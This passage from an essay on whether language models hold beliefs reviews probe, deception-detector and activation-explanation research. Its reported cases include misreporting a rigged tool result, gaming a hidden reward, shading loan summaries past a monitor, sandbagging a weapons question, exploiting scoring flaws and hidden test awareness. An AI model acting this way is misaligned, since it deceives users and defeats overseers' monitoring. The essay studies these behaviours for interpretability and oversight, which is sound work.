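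Every model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice of range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance. The other 12 used three framings, with four versions of each. They gave a probability above which to act, offered a bet, or stated how bad one kind of error was compared with another. Smolin and Wilder matched the versions across framings so that they implied the same threshold for acting. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20 percent, and screening is worthwhile above the same probability if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

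The degree of belief is a latent variable $z$ between 0 and 1, which means that nobody observes it directly and Smolin and Wilder infer it from the answers. If $a_j = 1$ stands for a yes to decision $j$, their formula is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the model answers yes on that decision, and $\beta_j$, which is always positive, reflects how sharply its choice depends on $z$. If, for some screening question, $\alpha_j$ is 2.77 and $\beta_j$ is 2, the model recommends screening 16 percent of the time when $z$ is 0.1, 50 percent when $z$ is 0.2 (its threshold for this decision), and 75 percent when $z$ is 0.3. A related formula covers the multiple-choice answers, and another makes the probability that the model states equal to $z$ on average.

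These restrictions make the test meaningful, because without them one number could encode any pattern of answers. Here a higher $z$ must always make a yes more likely, and $z$ must account for everything the 16 answers have in common. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two latent numbers and another with more flexible curves, but neither predicted noticeably better.

They estimated the formula's parameters from one set of cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is how often they put two cases in the right order (0.5 is chance). The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent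 of the variance in these models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and their choices tended to follow $z$ weakly, with a lot of noise.

For the best models, Smolin and Wilder's formula still made accurate predictions in a domain and a framing that they had not used to fit it. In these models, a single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made an equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief, though not in the form of probabilities.

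Congdon's worry therefore seems too strong for the best models answering ordinary questions, since their answers are consistent across quite different prompts. But none of the prompts asked a model to play a villain, so the results cover only one character answering many questions and leave open what happens to $z$ when the character changes.

They also don't show that there was one believer per case. Two competent doctors who read the same notes will often agree, and we could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's estimate without supposing that they share a mind. The 16 answers came from separate prompts, each with an instruction to reason before answering. Someone who assigns beliefs to instances would count 16 believers per case and take $z$ to describe what they had in common.

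### Branches from one trace

Smolin and Wilder ran further experiments that separate what instances share from what is peculiar to each. Like the work on resampling traces, these experiments rely on running the same model repeatedly from a chosen point. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they asked the model to reason about how likely the unknown fact was, without asking for a figure, and sampled five separate traces. They then asked for a probability five times from the end of each trace, which gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

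If the trace made no difference, answers that followed the same trace would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder calculated how much of the variance within a case the shared trace explained:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance between traces}}{\text{variance between traces} + \text{variance within traces}}$$

Suppose that a model writes two traces about whether Jamie is a werewolf. After one trace it gives probabilities of 20 and 40 percent, and after the other 40 and 60 percent. The averages for the two traces are 30 and 50, each 10 points from the overall average of 40, so the variance between traces is $10^2 = 100$. Each answer is also 10 points from the average for its own trace, so the variance within traces is 100 as well. The share is 100 out of 200, or half. (A proper estimate also allows for the fact that averages of so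 few answers differ partly by chance.)

Smolin and Wilder also found a figure of roughly half in most of their comparisons. This is a share of the variation among answers to a single case, so it doesn't mean that half of a belief comes from the trace. The variation itself may be small. If every answer about Jamie fell between 38 and 42 percent, the trace could explain half of the variance and still make little difference to the answer. The other half isn't necessarily noise, because the standard question about probability asks the model to reason before it answers, and some of the remaining variation may come from that further thinking after the traces branched.

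The model's probability reports might merely echo the wording of its traces. If a trace describes Jamie's behaviour as "suspicious", a high number is a natural way to continue. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment, sampling 20 traces for each case and asking all 16 questions after each one. They predicted the decisions that followed each trace from the probability reports that followed either the same trace or a different trace about the same case. They also predicted reports from decisions in the same way. Evidence from the same trace generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better. The trace had evidently changed something that affected both the model's reports about Jamie and how it would vote or bet, as a change of belief would.

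Evidence from a different trace still predicted the answers fairly well. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. On this evidence, what we call the belief about Jamie belongs partly to the model, which would lean the same way in most conversations about this game, and partly to the instance that has followed a particular line of thought.

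The model's weights can contribute general knowledge and a tendency to weigh evidence in a certain way, but they are unlikely to store a belief about Jamie, whose game the model may never have seen before. Together with the transcript, this knowledge and tendency dispose the model to reach a certain judgement, which happens in the instance. Similarly, a person's habits of mind dispose her to form a certain opinion of a new colleague.

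The belief can also change before the instance ends. If the trace about Jamie continued, a new argument might move the estimate from 30 to 50 percent, just as a conversation can change a person's estimate. So a particular degree of belief may last only for the passes that produce one paragraph, even if the instance lasts for thousands of passes.

The branching experiments didn't vary the persona, so they can't show whether the instance or the instance-persona is the better candidate. The same method could help if researchers applied it to a conversation in which the model changes character, and checked whether answers from before the change still predict decisions made after it. If the answers did, we would have less reason to think that one believer had replaced another.

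### Prediction and possession

Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. Predicting what something will do by ascribing a belief to it doesn't show that it has the belief. We can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, but many people regard this as only a manner of speaking. The results also don't show what in the network realises $z$, and Smolin and Wilder make no claim about it. They allow that language models may work quite differently from people.

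Goldstein answers the sceptic in a comment on the newsletter pauldfr by comparing beliefs to tectonic plates. Nobody says that the Earth merely acts as if it had plates. For Goldstein, plates are real if and only if the best geological theory includes them, which it does if and only if they help to explain what geologists observe. He thinks that what psychologists observe is behaviour, so beliefs are real if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. This view, which he and Lederman call "objective interpretationism", doesn't require structured representations inside the believer, though Goldstein allows that there may be some.

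The newsletter's author replies that we accept that plates exist because we infer that they are real things with causal powers. A sceptic could use this point to question $z$. A plate pushes against its neighbour, but Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from answers given in separate conversations, and perhaps no single state ever produced them all. The branching experiments weaken this objection somewhat because one trace changed many answers together, though it might have affected each answer by a different route.

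An interpretationist can deny that a belief must be a cause of this kind. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people ascribe to one another in everyday life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He argues that either can occur without the other, and that interpretationism is an attractive account of the everyday kind. If he is right, the sceptic and the interpretationist may both be correct about $z$, since only the sceptic is asking for an internal state.

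Goldstein's comparison also gives interpretationists a way to exclude the vacuum cleaner. Its program is short enough that we can predict where it will go without mentioning beliefs, so beliefs may not be part of the best theory of what it does. We currently have no similarly simple alternative for a language model. For an objective interpretationist, whether the model has beliefs depends on the best possible theory of it, not the best we have so far, so its beliefs don't depend on our ignorance. If a much better account of its circuits one day made talk of belief unnecessary, we would have learned that the model never had any beliefs.

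## What a reading of a model's internals can show

A developer who runs a probe on a chatbot usually wants to know something about the chatbot, such as whether it believes what it has just told a customer. The probe gives her a number computed from one vector. To get from there to a claim about belief, she has to establish four things:

- **Decoding.** The activations contain the information, and someone outside the network can recover it.
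- **Use.** The model relies on the information in working out what to write.
- **Role.** The model treats the information as true, rather than supposing it or ascribing it to a character.
- **Ownership.** The state belongs to the system as a whole, and not only to one of its parts.

### From a number to a belief

An accurate probe is evidence of decoding if it also works on sentences unlike those in its training set. Its accuracy doesn't show what the decoded information is about, because researchers choose the labels. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probes of Othello models gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or in terms of whose turn it was. A probe for truth might likewise be detecting what most people believe.

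Evidence of use comes from changing the state and seeing what follows, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

To establish a state's role, researchers can keep its content fixed and vary the attitude. A system that represents a war might believe one has broken out or might have one as its goal. In the experiment on Anna's cup, the state for "blue" was decodable and the model used it, but it was part of the model's account of Anna. How widely the model can use the information also matters. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not name the tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could use that belief to do both.

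Showing that information belongs to the system as a whole requires evidence from beyond a single forward pass. Researchers would have to find out whether the system can report the information, and whether the information affects what the system finally does and not just an intermediate step.

The philosophers discussed so far do not describe these steps, but their views imply different verdicts on them. Hornsby could accept decoding and use as facts about a mechanism, but would deny that any amount of such evidence makes a state of the mechanism a belief. Stich would count a state as a belief if the system could report it and reason freely with it. For Fodor and Lycan, once a state has the right role in the system, little more is needed to establish ownership. Someone who thinks that the system reasons only in its trace would grant ownership only once the information had shaped what the system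 wrote. Dänzer would ask when we can move from a statement about the network to one about the chatbot, and Rupert would drop the question of levels. Interpretationists can skip the steps, because they take a reading to be at most a clue to how the system will behave.

### When the probe and the trace disagree

Suppose the mock Darwin writes a reasoning trace before it answers. A user asks whether light could cross empty space. The system argues in its trace that a wave needs something to travel through, and it affirms the aether in its answer, but the probe classifies "the aether exists" as false. The system may be lying or playing a part. The probe may have picked up information that did not affect the system's judgement, or the system's beliefs may change from one context to another.

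If the system is lying, it affirms the aether to make the user believe something it takes to be false, so what it says should depend on what it expects the user to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A similar test would work on the mock Darwin. A liar has little reason to keep affirming the aether to a physicist who can't be fooled, whereas an actor or a sincere believer could still affirm it.

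A better test of role-play is to tell the model that it can stop. Smith and colleagues tried this with prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its posture and voice as if it were writing a story. After prompts like this, the researchers told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, and it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. A liar would still have its reasons to lie after being told it could stop, so a quick return to the truth suggests that the model had only been acting. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may take the invitation to stop as part of the story.

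Isolated information should make no difference to what the system does. On this explanation, part of the network registers that there is no aether, but the system judges that there is. The system would then affirm the aether in and out of character, to physicists and to children, and would include it in code that simulates light in a vacuum. Changing the state that the probe detects would not alter this behavior. If the code left out the aether, the system would be using the information, and a lie or a performance would be a better explanation.

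If the system's beliefs vary with context, it may really accept the aether in this conversation and reject it in others. Smith and colleagues think something similar happened when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to give up this claim, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The probe might still classify the aether claim as false because researchers trained it on sentences from other contexts, or because they took the reading before the trace changed the system's view. They could retrain the probe on uncontroversial facts within the same conversation and take a new reading at the end of the trace. If beliefs vary with context, this reading and the system's conduct should both indicate that it accepts the aether here and rejects it elsewhere. If the information is isolated, the system's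 conduct won't follow the reading in any context.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of how context could change a model's beliefs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether it would say a certain sentence. They treat the examples $x$ as evidence for the persona $c$ over its absence $c'$:

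$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Examples add to the last term, and steering the activations changes the prior odds, $p(c)/p(c')$. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and a set of examples multiplies them by 99. The model then gives the persona's answer half the time. Steering that multiplies the prior odds by 10 would raise this to 91 percent, so a small push can change behaviour a great deal when the odds are near even. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

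However, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's belief in the persona equals the probability of the persona's answer. Their results show that context and steering affect answers predictably, but the results would look the same if the model were only getting better at playing a narcissist.

Sturgeon and colleagues did not run all these tests on the mock Darwin, but their evidence favours role-play. The model often withdrew its claim about the aether when challenged, and it was more likely to withdraw falsehoods with low probe scores, which counts against isolation. Nothing suggests it was trying to mislead anyone.

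### Labelling deception

Researchers train a deception probe on activations from transcripts they have labelled honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough trustworthy labels to show how well such a probe works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as deceptive in this sense, researchers have to know what the system believes and wants.

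In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on them. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get the discrimination past the monitor, or might only have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but think only further investigation could settle it.

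In another example, the user says that a correct answer to a question about viruses will help to build a weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation suggests the model was probably not trying to fool the user, though a simple rule would label the answer deceptive because the model can give the right one.

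Smith and colleagues compare this with the study of animals. Observers usually know roughly what an animal wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are often unsure about both. In an ordinary conversation, the model only writes, so they also have no other behavior to compare with its words. Coding agents provide more evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its reports.

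Researchers who look for known falsehoods instead of deception still have to find out what the model knows. They can also train a false belief into a model, but then they have to check that the model acquired it. This risks circularity, because researchers want the probe to reveal what a system believes when they can't trust its statements, but they need to know what it believes to evaluate the probe. They could start with cases where the tests for lying, acting and isolation all agree, and hope that the probe also works on harder ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might succeed, but say researchers currently have no way to confirm that it has.

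A negative reading is inconclusive too. Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief, on which an internal representation may be sufficient for having a belief but isn't necessary. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to reveal an attack by another, without any internal state that stands for discovered attacks. The attacks may just result from its search for good moves. A system could likewise show a pattern of deception with no common internal state for a probe to find.

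### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers use a probe to answer one question they have chosen in advance. Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. While a system played chess, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement, held with 80 percent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then a goal of making that move. The log would have to omit a great deal, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences, such as that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers therefore suggests including only active attitudes or the most significant ones. A fuller version would also record which attitudes were the reasons for others.

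Existing methods supply parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features without a list of topics chosen in advance. One of them, for Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine or what attitude the system takes to them. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading whole propositions in a small artificial world. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match them, with results such as "Greg lives in Italy". Someone would still have to show that the model believed this about Greg and was not just keeping track of a story.

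Some newer methods produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two adapted copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a vector $h$ from a single layer and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible, and the researchers measure success as

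$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations encode "Claude's thoughts". The technical paper, however, reports that the method's descriptions of activations often contain invented details about the text, and recommends reading them for recurring themes.

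Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a real conflict between a model's internal states and its output. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces the effects of features supported this account. The descriptions contained references to deception only at the token where Claude misreported the result. The researchers therefore think that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. According to the prompt, users couldn't see the tool's output, so a further test would be to make it visible to them. If Claude then mentioned the discrepancy, it would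 be more likely that its original report was a lie.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true. Suppose the verbaliser describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the mention of "sorry" alone, so the claim about a decision could be false without lowering the score.

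In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 56 to 64 percent of the time against fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one to four false claims, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description matters. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to mention a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The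 researchers take this as evidence that the description captured a "latent belief".

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the state, but it doesn't establish what role the state plays. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that the edit could have the same effect in each case. One could also ask the edited model which numbers earn a reward, or have it advise another player. Those answers should change too if the state is a belief about the reward, but not if it is only a tendency to write odd numbers.

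A similar problem affects the method's most prominent use, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions pointed to such a suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the figures. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial, without any suspicion of a test, would give the same results.

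Each description also covers just one layer at one position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the automated scoring of its replies, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned flaws in the scoring, while those from about two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular biases but not the general idea behind them. A system doesn't lose a belief between one layer and another, so each description reports the contents of a layer, and it takes a further inference to say what the system believes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved results on auditing tasks by letting the method draw on several layers and positions. They also found that extended training could make the method worse at some of these tasks.

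Researchers can also question an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers gave an oracle a single activation and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The word "believe" comes from the researchers. The oracle could answer "evaluation" because the activation contains typical signs of a test, even if the model has drawn no conclusion from them.

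Vague or missing answers are also hard to interpret. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent.

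### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede think methods like these study models at the wrong level unless researchers tie them to behaviour in many contexts. Their main example is the difference between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. Suppose a woman planning a wedding thinks it will probably stay dry, but hires a tent and arranges everything as if it will rain. She accepts that it will rain without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so an internal state could pass many tests for belief and still be an acceptance. To tell them apart, we have to see how the state responds to changes in the evidence and the stakes. New evidence should change a belief, whereas an acceptance can also change because a mistake would have worse consequences.

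The same test would help with the mock Darwin. Researchers could make a satellite's safety depend on its answer without giving it any new evidence about light. If it then stopped relying on the aether, it had probably accepted the aether only for the conversation.

Friedman and Duede compare interpretability with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2017. Some fish navigate by producing electric fields. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that affect a wide area of the body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that prey produce signals that affect a much smaller area. When they tested such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

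For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the available tools and the preceding conversation. They also recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They cite work by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices changed. Friedman and Duede note that one can describe this result without saying the models believe anything.

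Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing against relying on a probe in a single setting, but less so against studying internals in general, because researchers can take readings while they vary the stakes and the evidence. Behavioural evidence also has limits, because a system that is keeping up a lie may answer consistently however often we question it. Internal evidence might then be the first sign that something is wrong. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals may produce important results, but deny that it matters most.

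A reading of a model's internals can be useful even if it doesn't reveal a belief. Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts about belief, think that a deception detector "with any signal at all" would help to reduce risks. Descriptions generated from activations have already led researchers to real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who had written in English, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before any appeared in the reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In the model that favored chocolate, AI agents with access to the descriptions could find the underlying cause without seeing the model's training data.

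A description of a model's internals can become more useful while becoming less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made descriptions better for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. A developer can still use such a description as a warning without believing every sentence in it.

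But anyone who gives this reply must concede something to Friedman and Duede. Developers have reason to trust a warning only if they have compared earlier readings with what models then did, and that comparison requires evidence about behaviour in a range of contexts. They have few confirmed cases of strategic deception to compare. A probe that works in ordinary conversations may also fail in unusual ones, as when a conversation about chakras reversed the scores in Gemma 3 27B. If a reading has a good record, it can justify investigating a system before the system does any harm. Accusing the system of lying requires more evidence, because a liar must itself take what it says to be false.
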